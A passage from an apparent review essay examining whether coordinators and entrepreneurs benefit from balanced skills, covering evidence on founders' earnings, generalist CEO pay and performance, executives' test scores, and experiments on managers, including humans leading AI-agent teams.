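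Entrepreneurs earned about 9 percent less per hour than comparable employees, so ability has to make up that difference before self-employment pays more. Hartog and colleagues estimate that only people in the top 7 or 8 percent of general ability would earn more as entrepreneurs, though this threshold is very uncertain. An additional standard deviation of technical ability was worth 10 to 12 percentage points more to an entrepreneur than to an employee, while clerical ability was worth 8 to 11 points less.

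Hartog and colleagues measured balance by how much each person's five scores varied relative to that person's average. One standard deviation more unevenness lowered earnings by 3 percent when people worked for themselves, and made no difference when they worked for someone else. This held after controlling for the level of ability. Between two founders with the same average skill, the one with more even skills tended to earn more, which supports Lazear. If strong skills could fully make up for weak ones, unevenness should not have lowered the earnings of the self-employed.

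The effect is small, about a fifth of what a standard deviation of general ability is worth to an entrepreneur. The five abilities are also not quite what Lazear had in mind, since someone who codes symbols quickly and understands pulleys may know nothing about marketing. But Aldén and colleagues, using different tests in a different country, also find that people with balanced abilities tend to earn more from self-employment. The two studies, which both measured balance before people's careers had begun, therefore agree about earnings but not about entry.

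Many people seem not to choose the role that brings the higher income, although Lazear assumes they do. This may explain why balance did not draw Americans into entrepreneurship even though it paid. General ability, if anything, made people slightly less likely to choose self-employment, even though it paid better there. Hartog and colleagues point to research suggesting that people become entrepreneurs mainly for autonomy, and accept longer hours and often lower pay to get it. If that's right, who founds firms is a poor guide to who would run them well, and much of the literature has tested Lazear's theory on who becomes an entrepreneur when it should have looked at how well entrepreneurs do.

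The evidence linking varied experience to higher earnings is weaker than the evidence for balanced abilities. Åstebro and Yong (2016), in *Invention Quality and Entrepreneurial Earnings*, surveyed 770 inventors who had brought their inventions to market. Inventors with experience in more varied occupations or industries tended to have better inventions, and either kind of variety could substitute for the other. But inventors who had worked in fewer industries earned more. Åstebro and Yong suggest that people with a great deal of both kinds of variety come up with many ideas that turn out not to be technically feasible or financially viable.

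This counts less against Lazear's theory than it appears to, because the theory gives a café owner no reason to have also worked in mining and insurance, and each move to a new industry takes time she could have spent learning about cafés. The loss of income among Canadians who had worked in many occupational fields is harder to reconcile with the theory, because those fields are much closer to the skills it describes.

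Stuetzer, Goethner and Cantner, in *Do balanced skills help nascent entrepreneurs to make progress*, followed innovative start-up projects over time and found that founders with a sufficiently broad set of skills completed more of the steps between having an idea and having an operating firm. However, a firm can complete every step and still have no customers.

Where people worked may matter more than how varied their work was. *Prior Work Experience and Entrepreneurship* (Gendron-Carrier, 2023) used Canadian tax records to follow people from age 25 between 2001 and 2012. To account for selection, it sorted people into hidden types based on their earnings and career choices, and let each type gain differently from experience. Earlier work was of limited value to entrepreneurs unless they had done it in high-quality firms. The gain was largest for the roughly 9 percent of the population who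 had a comparative advantage in running a business mainly because they had poor prospects as employees. For them, five years in high-quality firms more than doubled what they could initially earn as entrepreneurs.

Gendron-Carrier regards this as broadly consistent with Lazear, since people who lack entrepreneurial skills can acquire them at a good employer. But the study measures the quality of the firms, not the variety of the work, so someone who spent five years doing one thing at an excellent company would count as having the right experience.

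### Managers who become founders

Muendler, Rauch and Koyama (2025), in *Which Individuals Create Jobs?*, think their evidence from Brazil favors Robert Lucas's idea of a separate managerial talent, which Lazear's model does not include. They linked official records of about 52 million job departures between 2002 and 2014 to ownership records for new limited-liability firms. Every new firm in the data had at least one employee.

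Only 5 percent of the people who left jobs had been managers of some kind, but they made up 19 percent of the founders and accounted for 27 percent of the jobs in the new firms. Muendler and colleagues compared people who had left the same employer in the same year, and adjusted for occupation group, wage, education, age, sex, length of service and reason for leaving. About 1 percent of workers founded a firm. Having been a mid-level manager added 3.0 percentage points to the chance of founding one, and having been a director added 4.8. Compared with founders who had never managed anyone, founders who had been directors started with about 40 percent more employees, and those who had been mid-level managers started with 18 percent more.

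Differences in ability and education seem too small to account for the managers' advantage. Muendler and colleagues calculated that managers' wages, schooling and other standard characteristics would give them an advantage of 1.1 percentage points, only 37 percent of the 3.0 points associated with having been a manager. They attribute the 3.0 points to managerial talent.

The method doesn't fully support this label. "Talent" here is whatever remains after the adjustments, which would include ambition, savings, confidence, or things people learn only by managing. It could also include skill balance. Managers often deal with several functions, and in Lazear's Stanford data people with varied roles were more likely to become senior managers as well as founders. Muendler and colleagues did not measure the variety of anyone's career, so their results can't be used to distinguish Lazear's explanation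 from Lucas's. Past wages are also an imperfect measure of ability, so the remainder will include some of the ability they miss.

The paper's other main finding suggests a more mundane explanation. Muendler and colleagues looked for other occupations that produced as many founders, and firms as large, as management did. Purchasing did, but technical occupations and sales as a whole did not. Within sales, people from industries that sell mainly to other businesses founded more and larger firms than those from industries that sell to consumers. People in all these jobs build relationships with other companies. A buyer who has spent ten years with suppliers knows which of them deliver on time, and they know that she pays her bills. She can bring those relationships to a new firm even if she doesn't have broad skills or a rare gift for management.

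### Does AI change who becomes a founder?

A founder who can't write a contract or a computer program can now ask an AI model to do it. If a founder is limited by her weakest skill, this should help people with uneven skills most, and specialists of every sort should start more businesses.

Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, looked for such a change in the LinkedIn profiles of nearly a million Americans. They compared people whose earlier careers were in industries that now use AI heavily with people from other industries, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The share of founders among people with a research or engineering background rose by about 0.18 percentage points more for those from AI-heavy industries. There was no corresponding rise among people without that background. The effect grew with the length of research experience,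 up to 14 years.

So only one group of specialists responded. AI seems more likely to have made these engineers' technical expertise more valuable than to have supplied the business skills they lacked. Yan and Zhou find a similar pattern after 2012, when a breakthrough in image recognition set off an earlier wave of AI. Researchers in exposed industries then became about 58 percent more likely to found their first firm in a given year. AI systems of that time could not draft a business plan or answer a customer's letter, so they can hardly have filled gaps in anyone's commercial skills. Yan and Zhou also attribute the pattern in both waves to technical expertise becoming more valuable.

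The later result is small compared with the 7 to 8 percent of profiles that list a founder's title, and job titles are a rough guide to what people do. Many technology companies also laid off engineers soon after ChatGPT came out, and some of them may have started firms because they had lost their jobs. The data end in early 2025, before AI agents could do much of the work of a small company. It is still unclear whether today's systems make breadth less necessary for founders.

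### What survives

Lazear's most specific claim has held up fairly well. People with even abilities earn a little more in self-employment than equally able people with uneven abilities, but have no such advantage as employees. There is weaker support for the claim that people can prepare to found a firm by working in varied roles. Syme and Mueller's study of displaced workers supports it, but Silva's study of Italians does not. The most likely answer is that acquired breadth helps somewhat, but much less than a simple comparison of founders and employees would suggest. Studies of success have linked varied careers to lower incomes about as often as to good outcomes.

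General ability seems to matter more than balance, at least when researchers measure both in the same people. This is easy to miss because people with higher ability are not especially keen to become entrepreneurs.

Most of these studies are also only loosely about coordination. Silva counts self-employed people without employees as entrepreneurs, and the American survey includes independent bookkeepers and shopkeepers. A bookkeeper who works alone needs several skills to do all the work, rather than to choose and judge specialists. The Brazilian founders all had staff, but nobody measured how balanced their skills were.

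## Are chief executives paid for breadth, and do their firms gain from it?

Chief executives of large companies spend much of their time coordinating other people, so they are a better test than the self-employed of the idea that coordinators are generalists. In *Leadership*, Lazear (2010) reused his survey of Stanford business graduates to see who reached top management posts, such as chief executive or chief financial officer. Among alumni with at least 15 years of experience, the chance that their next job would be such a post was 2 percent for those who had held one or two roles and 18 percent for those who had held five or more.

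These figures aren't adjusted for other differences between the two groups. When Lazear adjusted for sex, years of experience and year of graduation, an extra 3.4 roles (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a top post by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of 7 percent. Varied roles therefore matter much less than the jump from 2 to 18 percent suggests.

Lazear's explanation is that leaders face problems from every part of the business, so very able people solve more of them if they have no weak field. He expects an exception in new technical fields, where most of the hard problems are technical. His data include only 19 top posts in high-tech industries, which is too few to test this.

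In Silva's Italian data, the link between roles and entrepreneurship disappeared when people were compared only with themselves over time. The link Lazear found between roles and top posts gets stronger under the same comparison. Each additional role went with a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the chance of holding a top post within a person's career, against 0.2 points between different people. He infers that people with less natural aptitude for leading compensate by taking on more roles. But a person's count of past roles can only go up, and top posts tend to come late. Lazear adjusts for experience as if each year added the same amount to a person's chances, so if promotions bunch together late in a career, some of that bunching will look like an effect of roles.

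He also found that alumni with better grades earned more but were less likely to reach a top post. Stanford admits few people with poor grades unless they have some other outstanding quality, and that quality may be more useful in management. So the finding doesn't necessarily mean that academic ability is bad for leaders.

### Why firms might pay more for general skills

In 1970, the average chief executive of a large American company received just over 20 times a production worker's pay in salary and bonus. By 2000, the ratio was nearly 90. Companies also hired more chief executives from outside, who made up 14.9 percent of new appointments in the 1970s and 26.5 percent from 1990 to 2000. In *Managerial Capital and the Market for CEOs*, Murphy and Zábojník (2006) attribute both trends to a rise in the value of general managerial skills relative to knowledge of a particular firm. They suggest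 that managers can now learn more about running any company from economics, accounting and finance, and that computers let newcomers look up facts about customers and suppliers that once took years to learn.

In their argument, executives bargain over pay, and the most that rival firms would offer sets the minimum. Suppose an executive adds $10 million a year to her firm but could add only $4 million elsewhere, because the rest depends on knowing her colleagues and customers. Rival firms will offer up to $4 million, so her own firm has to pay at least that much. Now suppose general skills become more important, so that she adds $9 million at her own firm and could add $7 million elsewhere. Her minimum pay rises from $4 million to $7 million, even though she adds $1 million less to her firm. A pay premium for general skills therefore doesn't show that firms with generalists do better.

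Pay patterns fit this account. Chief executives hired from outside the firm earned 6.5 percent more than insiders in the 1970s and 21.6 percent more in the 1990s. Industries in which outside hires were ten percentage points more common paid their chief executives about 13 percent more. If high pay came mainly from executives' influence over friendly directors, insiders should have earned more than outsiders, because they have had longer to build relationships with the board.

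Murphy and Zábojník acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the shift in skills. They use an MBA as a rough proxy for general skills, and the share of new chief executives with one rose from 13.8 to 28.7 percent. They expected the share to rise more among outside hires, but by the 1990s insiders were more likely to have an MBA.

Frydman (2019), in *Rising Through the Ranks*, measured general skills more directly, by executives' education and how far they had moved between kinds of work. Executives' pay and mobility were low from the 1930s to the mid-1970s and then rose, and those with more general skills were paid more and changed jobs more. *Executive Compensation*, by Frydman and Saks, shows that median executive pay was almost flat from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1970s, although firms grew a great deal. This counts against the idea that pay simply follows firm size.

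Careers may not have become broader in every sense. Cappelli and Hamori's *The Path to the Top* compared the top executives of the hundred largest American companies in 1980 and 2001. The later group reached their positions about four years faster and held fewer jobs on the way.

### Calculating breadth from a résumé

The best-known evidence on pay comes from Custódio and colleagues, who followed 4,451 chief executives of large and mid-sized American companies from 1993 to 2007. Their "general ability index" weights its five career facts as follows:

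index = 0.268*X*₁ + 0.312*X*₂ + 0.309*X*₃ + 0.218*X*₄ + 0.153*X*₅

*X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ count positions, firms and industries. *X*₄ records experience as chief executive elsewhere, and *X*₅ records experience at a conglomerate. Each is expressed in standard deviations from the average. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the weighted sum that best captures what several measures have in common. The index has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

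The table works out the index for two invented executives, using the averages and standard deviations in the data.

| | Average (standard deviation) | Executive A | Adds to A's index | Executive B | Adds to B's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 5.75 (3.23) | 8 | 0.19 | 8 | 0.19 |
| Firms | 1.78 (1.90) | 3 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.13 |
| Industries | 1.52 (1.58) | 3 | 0.29 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Chief executive elsewhere | 0.35 (0.48) | Yes | 0.29 | No | −0.16 |
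| Conglomerate | 0.74 (0.44) | Yes | 0.09 | No | −0.26 |
| Index | | | 1.06 | | −0.46 |

Custódio and colleagues classify executives whose index is above the median for the year as generalists and the rest as specialists. The median is about −0.18 overall, so A is a generalist and B a specialist. But A may have worked in finance all along, while B ran production, sales, personnel and accounts in turn. Lazear's theory would then favor B. If B's only employer had been a conglomerate, her index would be −0.11, which would make her a generalist even though she had done the same work.

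### The generalist premium

Generalists in the data received an average of $5.7 million a year and specialists $3.4 million. Much of this gap has other causes, such as generalists' tendency to run larger firms. Custódio and colleagues adjusted for the firm's sales, age, profitability, market value relative to assets, share returns, volatility and diversification. They also adjusted for the executive's age and time in the job, and for whether the executive had an MBA, came from outside the firm or chaired the board. After these adjustments, generalists earned 19 percent more than specialists, or about $850,000 a year. An increase of one standard deviation on the index was associated with 12 percent higher pay, or about half a million dollars.

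The pay premium for breadth was about 14 percent in comparisons within the same firm over time and 11 percent in comparisons within the same executive's career. Inborn talent can't explain the 11 percent figure.

Firms paid the most for breadth when they hired from outside. When an outsider from the top quarter of the index replaced a chief executive from the other three quarters, pay rose by about 27 percent. Pay rose less when firms promoted a generalist from within, and that increase could be due to chance.

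The premium also seems to depend on the task. Among newly appointed chief executives, it was about 23 percent in firms with poor recent profits, which often need restructuring, and 13 percent in others. It was about 23 percent in firms that made large acquisitions and 15 percent in the rest. Given the margins of error, either difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the premium depends on industry upheaval, since it was large in industries going through upheaval and not detectable in those with little.

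### Do firms with generalists perform better?

Custódio and colleagues found no significant relation between the index and profit margin, return on equity, market value relative to assets, or share returns. They looked at changes within firms over time and compared the three years after a chief executive's appointment with the year before it.

Generalists could still be worth their pay without having a visible effect. At a company with the sample's median sales of about $1.3 billion, half a million dollars is 0.04 percent of sales. The estimate for profit margins has a margin of error of about one percentage point, some 25 times as large. Even replacing the chief executive has a modest effect. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025) compares real changes of chief executive with randomly assigned fake ones at firms with stable leadership. It estimates that a better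 chief executive raises a firm's performance by 3 percent and a worse one lowers it by 2 percent. Breadth could account for only part of such a difference.

Custódio and colleagues favor efficient matching as the explanation. If boards appoint generalists where breadth is useful and specialists where it isn't, the two groups of firms may perform equally well, even though swapping their leaders would hurt both. They cite two executives who left General Electric after competing for its top job. James McNerney did well at the manufacturer 3M, while Robert Nardelli's general skills were a poor match for the retailer Home Depot. These judgements were made in hindsight, but some systematic evidence also shows that fit matters. According to Board Agenda's *CEOs who play to type win the market* (2021), generalists are more likely to buy companies in unrelated industries and specialists to buy related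 ones, and investors tend to reward deals that fit the executive's type.

According to the bargaining account, generalists earn more because other firms would hire them, and their pay may absorb whatever extra value they create. This explains why the premium is largest for outside hires. It also fits the finding that generalist chief executives take an average of 8 months to find a new position after a forced departure, compared with 20 months for specialists.

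But firms rarely hire each other's chief executives. In *The Market for CEOs*, Cziraki and Jenter (2020) studied appointments at S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2012. More than 80 percent of new chief executives were insiders, meaning current or former employees or board members. Only about 3 percent came straight from the top job at another firm. The earlier rise in outside hiring had stopped. The largest fifth of these companies chose insiders 91 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the smallest fifth, even though general skill should be worth most in companies with the most to manage.

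Outsiders cost about $1.5 million more in their first full year, which Cziraki and Jenter consider too little to explain boards' strong preference for insiders. They think it more likely that knowledge of the firm is very valuable, or that boards can judge insiders more accurately than outsiders. Neither explanation rules out bargaining, because an outside offer can raise an executive's pay even if she turns it down, and an insider may have worked elsewhere earlier. But boards so rarely hire the people who have most clearly shown transferable skill that it is hard to believe they value it most.

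The index may also be a poor measure of the breadth that matters. Random errors in a measure usually make its effects look smaller, which could explain why the index doesn't predict performance, but they should also weaken its relation to pay. The heavy weight the index gives to moves between employers could explain both results. Executives who move may be better known to other firms and quicker to leave, so they could command higher pay without being better coordinators.

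Talent may also explain why generalist executives earn more. Custódio and colleagues argue against this partly because executives' index scores in 2007 did not significantly predict their pay in the 1990s. But the estimate was still about 8 percent higher pay per standard deviation, and it only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The test is weak evidence either way, because a 2007 score also includes the breadth an executive already had in the 1990s.

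Mueller, Georgakakis and colleagues (2020), in *The curse of extremes*, studied 197 chief executive appointments at large companies and found that starting pay rose with the breadth of the new executive's career up to a point, then fell. They suggest that people who change firms and industries too often never learn any of them in depth.

### When a chief executive dies suddenly

If firms choose leaders who suit them, a better test would remove chief executives at random. Betzer, Lee and colleagues come close to this in *Are Generalists Beneficial to Corporate Shareholders?*, which studies 164 executives who died suddenly, 101 of them chief executives. Share returns around the announcement of a chief executive's death were 2.3 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the executive's score on the index. They found no such pattern for chairmen or presidents. They found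 the same relation in a larger sample of chief executives who left for other reasons unrelated to the firm's condition, and profits afterwards tended to be weaker when the successor had a narrower career.

This is the strongest evidence that generalists benefit their firms, and it suggests that matching hid an effect in the earlier comparisons. But only the timing of an executive's death is random, not which firms had hired generalists. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, and investors, like boards, may overrate an impressive résumé. Part of the fall in share prices could come from the difficulty of replacing a generalist at short notice. After sudden deaths, share prices rose when the firm appointed a generalist successor, but small firms and those based in rural areas account for this result.

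### Patents, and the laws that push managers across industries

Broad experience might be especially useful for finding new ideas. Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2017, final version 2019) found in *Do General Managerial Skills Spur Innovation?* that firms whose chief executives scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 7 to 19 percent more patents. Other inventors also cited these firms' patents more often. The relation held within a single executive's time at one firm, during which the score can change if, for example, the executive joins another company's board. But successful innovation may also lead other companies to invite a firm's chief executive onto their boards, which would raise the score.

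To deal with this problem, Custódio and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join or start a rival after they leave. Strict enforcement makes it harder for managers to move within their industry, so more of them move to a different one and gain broader experience. The researchers averaged the strictness of enforcement over the places and years of each executive's career. Executives who had worked under stricter enforcement had higher index scores, and the breadth that enforcement predicted was associated with more patents.

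This helps explain why some executives have broader careers, but only if the laws don't affect a firm's patents in some other way. To reduce that risk, the researchers also tried using only the law in force at the executive's first job. They acknowledge that the method still doesn't explain why a particular firm hired a generalist. A company about to invest in new technology may look for one.

Knowledge is also only part of the proposed explanation for the effect. Custódio and colleagues find that a firm's patents become more similar to those of companies on whose boards its chief executive sits, which suggests that executives bring ideas back. But they also think generalists take more risks because they can find another job if a project fails. A generous severance agreement might make a specialist equally willing to take risks.

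The result doesn't seem to hold everywhere. In *Generalist versus specialist CEO and R&D commitment*, Agnihotri and Bhattacharya (2025) studied 253 Indian firms and found that specialists were more likely than generalists to invest in research and development. In *Generalist managers and firm innovation worldwide* (2025), generalists were associated with less innovation in countries with stricter patent systems, where specialized knowledge may be more important.

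Studies of other outcomes also conflict. *Do generalist CEOs reduce corporate default risk?* (Safiullah, Baghdadi and Goergen, 2025) finds that generalists make default less likely by reducing swings in profits and share prices. But CFA Institute's *The Dark Side of CEO Ability* (2015) reports that investors seem to demand a higher return from firms that generalists run. *Generalist CEOs and operational efficiency* (2025) finds that firms with higher-scoring chief executives operate less efficiently, especially if the firm or its board is small. The result for small firms appears to conflict with the evidence from sudden deaths, in which small firms seemed to benefit most from a generalist successor.

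In *The Breadth Premium*, Puutio (2025) builds an index of breadth for 650 chief executives whose firms make up about 85 percent of the American stock market, and argues that breadth helps leaders adapt to uncertainty. But Puutio writes that the paper still awaits data checks and new regressions, so it can't yet resolve these conflicts.

### Is the premium evidence that coordination requires breadth?

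The pay data show that some firms compete for executives with broad careers, especially when they hire from outside or their industry is changing quickly. Breadth is probably useful to some chief executives, because these boards are unlikely to all be mistaken, and share price movements after executives' sudden deaths suggest that many are not.

That is a much weaker claim than that coordination requires broad experience. Every chief executive in the data coordinates specialists, yet Custódio and colleagues classify about half of them as specialists themselves. Michael Dell of Dell and John Mackey of Whole Foods, who each founded and ran a large company, are among those with the lowest scores. If coordinating many specialists required experience of many firms and industries, neither could have done it for long.

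Dell and Mackey may still have had balanced skills, since a founder can learn most parts of a business without leaving it. The index can't measure this, so the premium is poor evidence for or against Lazear's theory. Pay depends on what other firms would offer, and they will offer more for experience they can use. Someone who coordinates well only because she knows her own firm's specialists may be just as valuable to that firm and still earn less.

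## How much general ability do good managers have?

General ability affects how well an executive does things she has never done before. It is hard to distinguish from breadth of experience on a résumé, because an able person may get more job offers and so end up with a more varied career. But the difference matters for coordinators. If they need breadth, they have to spend years in or near the fields of the specialists they will judge. If they need general ability instead, a bright newcomer can learn enough about each field as the work requires.

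### Test scores at eighteen

The Swedish military used to test almost every man in the country at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with records of who ran Swedish companies from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had been chief executives. They took the tests before they had much of a career, so neither running a company nor doing varied work can have raised their scores.

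The tests of cognitive ability covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial skill and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and gave him a single score for noncognitive ability, which includes willingness to take responsibility, persistence, emotional stability and initiative. The third measure was height, which predicts earnings in many studies. The table compares the median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) with other Swedish men.

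| Measure | Share of men below the median large-company chief |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability at 18 | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability at 18 | 92% |
| Height at 18 | 74% |
| The three combined | 95% |
| Labor income as an adult | 99.9% |

The combined measure weights noncognitive ability at 58 percent, cognitive ability at 31 percent and height at 12 percent. Adams and colleagues based these weights on how well each trait predicts becoming a chief executive. This might make chief executives look more exceptional than they are, but other weights gave similar results.

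The heads of large companies were clever at 18, but not extraordinarily so. Fewer than a fifth were in the top 5 percent for cognitive ability, and on average they scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers. They stood out more for character, which psychologists assessed in interviews. The median head of a small company scored above 77 percent of men on the combined measure. Founders who ran their own family firms scored lower than the chief executives of companies without a controlling family.

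Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. The evidence that they are not sufficient is very strong. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of these traits than the median large-company chief, and about 18,000 of them worked as managers. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those managers ran a large company during the seven years. Some may have preferred a lower position, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

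High ability is necessary only in the loose sense that a low score made the top job unlikely. There was no sharp cutoff. Half of the large-company chiefs had, by definition, a worse combination of traits than the median chief, and 31 percent were outside the top quarter of men in cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues suggest that beyond some threshold, experience, connections and luck may matter more than further ability.

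The traits also explain little about which chief executives do best, accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in the size of the firms these men ran and 9 percent of the variation in their pay. Large-company chiefs earned about 12 times as much as the rest of the population, and 9.7 times as much after adjustment for the three traits. A two-day examination at 18 is a rough guide to a man's abilities at 50, so the true links are probably somewhat stronger, but they would have to be many times stronger to explain most of the differences in pay.

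### What interviewers see in candidates

Companies choose chief executives from people in mid-career, and some pay for a detailed assessment first. The consulting firm ghSMART interviews each candidate for about four hours, asking for examples of what they did in every job. The interviewer then grades about 30 characteristics, such as persistence, teamwork and analytical skill. *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) studied 2,603 of these assessments.

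They summarized the grades with factor analysis, which identifies grades that tend to rise and fall together across people and models each such pattern as the effect of one underlying trait, called a factor. Each candidate then gets a score on every factor, so a few numbers can replace 30 grades.

Four factors explained more than half of the variation. The table shows how candidates for chief executive differed from candidates for chief financial officer on these factors.

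| Factor | Candidates for chief executive | Candidates for finance chief |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Higher grades on nearly everything | Lower grades on nearly everything |
| Execution or interpersonal skill | Fast, aggressive, hold people accountable | Respectful, good listeners, open to criticism |
| Charisma or analysis | Enthusiastic and persuasive | Analytical and organized |
| Strategy or detail | Strategic and creative | Attentive to detail |

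These are average differences, and many individuals don't fit them. They are plausible differences between a coordinator and a specialist in the same company. The candidates for the coordinating job had higher general ability on average, but also a different style. Their strengths in execution have more to do with using authority than with knowing many fields.

"General ability" here means the tendency to get good grades on everything, including integrity and listening, rather than a score on a reasoning test. An interviewer impressed by a candidate may grade every characteristic a little higher, which would produce the same pattern. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Kaplan and Sorensen report that their results barely change when they allow for some interviewers being more generous than others. But this check can't rule out that an interviewer was too generous to the candidates she liked.

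The interviewers also knew which job each candidate was being considered for, and their expectations of a chief executive may have influenced how they rated candidates for that job. Kaplan and Sorensen therefore followed the careers of people whom ghSMART had assessed for other jobs. About 10 percent later became chief executives somewhere. In the draft, a score one standard deviation higher on general ability raised this chance by about a fifth, from roughly 10 percent to 12 percent. Leaning toward execution, charisma or strategy raised it by similar amounts. The assessments therefore help predict who becomes a chief executive, but general ability was only one of four traits that mattered about equally.

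In the draft, Kaplan and Sorensen also separate general ability from breadth of career. Research assistants read the reports and judged that 35 percent of the candidates had had broad careers. When Kaplan and Sorensen controlled for this judgement, they still found that companies were more likely to hire candidates with high general ability, so the companies weren't just rewarding varied résumés.

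General ability and execution skills predicted success in *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?*, an earlier paper by Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen on 316 candidates at companies backed by buyout and venture capital investors. But in the larger sample, companies choosing among candidates for chief executive favored general ability and interpersonal skills. Candidates one standard deviation higher in general ability were 25 percent more likely to be hired, and those one standard deviation higher in interpersonal skills were 18 percent more likely. Kaplan and Sorensen infer that boards give too much weight to interpersonal skills.

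They may be right, but another explanation is possible. If boards turn down most abrasive candidates, the few they hire probably have some other outstanding strength, so abrasive chief executives would do well on average even if abrasiveness did not help them. Companies that investors bought to change quickly may also need more forceful leaders than other companies.

Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen (2024), in *Have CEOs Changed?*, extended the data to 4,939 candidates assessed between 2000 and 2019. From 2009 on, after the financial crisis, the average candidate for chief executive had lower assessed ability than before, but those whom companies hired did not. Perhaps companies began to assess a wider range of people before they chose. The chief executives hired after the crisis were more analytical, more attentive to detail and less charismatic than those hired before it. So companies seem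 to have kept much the same standard of ability while their preferences about style changed.

Decressin and colleagues also found that able chief executives tended to work with other able executives. This fits Lazear's assumption that a coordinator's skill raises what her specialists produce, because a company would then gain most from pairing an able coordinator with able specialists. But a rich or well-known company can attract good people to every position, whether or not they make each other more productive. Either way, there is no sign that companies use able coordinators to make up for weak specialists.

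### Assigning managers at random

In all of these data, companies and managers chose each other. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned managers to teams at random to find out what managers themselves contribute. The researchers brought 555 people, mostly students, to a laboratory in Britain and formed 728 teams, each with one manager and two workers. Each manager led four different teams.

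The teams had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and the manager decided who worked on which kind. A team's overall score was its lowest score on any of the three kinds. This resembles Lazear's model, except that the result was limited by the team's weakest kind of work instead of the founder's weakest skill. The manager's screen showed the lowest score but not which kind of problem it came from, so managers had to ask.

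Everyone had already taken individual tests on the three kinds of problem. Weidmann and colleagues used these results to predict each team's score, then compared it with the actual score. Suppose a manager's four teams beat their predictions by 3, 1, 4 and 0 points. Her estimated contribution is the average, 2 points per team. One good result could be luck, but if the same manager's teams keep beating their predictions, she is probably the reason.

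A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's performance by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a median team to about the 59th percentile. Without the adjustment for skill at the problems, the effect was 0.28, about as much as a team gained from workers who were one standard deviation better at the problems. About half of the managers were chosen by lottery. The estimates for them are less certain, and one, 0.18, could be due to chance.

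The lottery managers are still the best group for finding out which abilities matter, because they were assigned the role at random, whether or not they wanted it. Two abilities predicted their contribution: fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (correlation 0.22), and economic decision-making skill (0.23). In the test of decision-making skill, people assign imaginary workers to tasks, which resembles part of a coordinator's job. Skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes made no difference, and neither did sex, age or years of work experience. No personality trait was a reliable predictor.

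Each of the two correlations accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences in managers' measured contributions. Four short rounds give an imprecise measure of a manager's contribution, so the true correlations are probably stronger. The estimates also have a wide margin of error because there were only 90 lottery managers.

In the other sessions, the people who most wanted to be managers got the job. Their teams did about 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that people who want to lead are better at it. These volunteers tended to overrate their own performance, and the more outgoing ones did worse. Charisma may therefore help someone become a chief executive without improving her team's performance.

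Weidmann and colleagues also used the lottery managers' results to compare ways of choosing managers. Picking the people with the best decision-making scores would have produced better managers than picking those who were best at the problems themselves. Skill at coordinating work is therefore at least partly separate from skill at doing it, even when the work is this simple.

Good managers kept track of where work was needed. At the end of a round, 13 percent of teams had someone working on problems that could no longer raise the team's score, compared with 7 percent for managers one standard deviation above average. Good managers were also more likely to give workers the problems they were best at. Their workers solved problems faster than the workers' own test results predicted, even though they earned nothing extra for it. Together, these three differences explain about 29 percent of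 the variation in managers' contributions.

### From the laboratory to a supermarket

Eight minutes of puzzles may have little to do with management, so Weidmann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the careers of 73 of the managers, whom they found on LinkedIn. Managers who had scored one standard deviation higher in the laboratory had received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with a usual rate of about 0.25. The difference is large, but the group was small and early in their careers.

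The researchers also gave similar tests to store managers at a South American grocery chain. They estimated each manager's effect on sales from how sales changed when managers moved between stores. In the 94 cases they could use, managers with decision-making scores one standard deviation higher were 0.19 standard deviations better at raising sales. Fluid intelligence did not predict performance, and managers who were better at reading emotions did slightly worse, if anything.

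The chain had already selected these managers, and perhaps most of them were smart enough that a little more intelligence made no difference. That would fit the Swedish evidence for a loose threshold. But with so few managers, the study could easily have missed a small benefit of intelligence.

The paper estimates that a store's sales rose by 25 percent when it got a manager one standard deviation above average, a surprisingly large effect for one person in a chain with standard procedures. The researchers used the same sales records to rate managers and to measure their effect on a new store, so managers' luck could have inflated the estimate. The company also chose which managers moved to which stores rather than assigning them at random.

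The laboratory task leaves out several parts of a coordinator's job. The managers did not choose the goal, hire anyone or deal with a conflict that had lasted for months. Lazear's founders need balanced skills to judge specialists, but these managers were given each worker's exact test scores on all three kinds of problem, so the experiment can't show whether breadth would have helped them. The participants had an average of two and a half years of work experience, so few can have had varied careers.

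### Leading teams of AI agents

In a later experiment, reported in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents. Every team had a leader and three followers, who communicated by text. The AI followers ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

The teams solved puzzles such as identifying a rare fish and the virus it had caught. Each member had some clues that nobody else had, and some clues were irrelevant. The followers could talk only to the leader, who had to ask for the clues, combine them and say how likely each of five answers was. If the clues ruled out three answers and didn't distinguish between the other two, the correct response was 50 percent for each.

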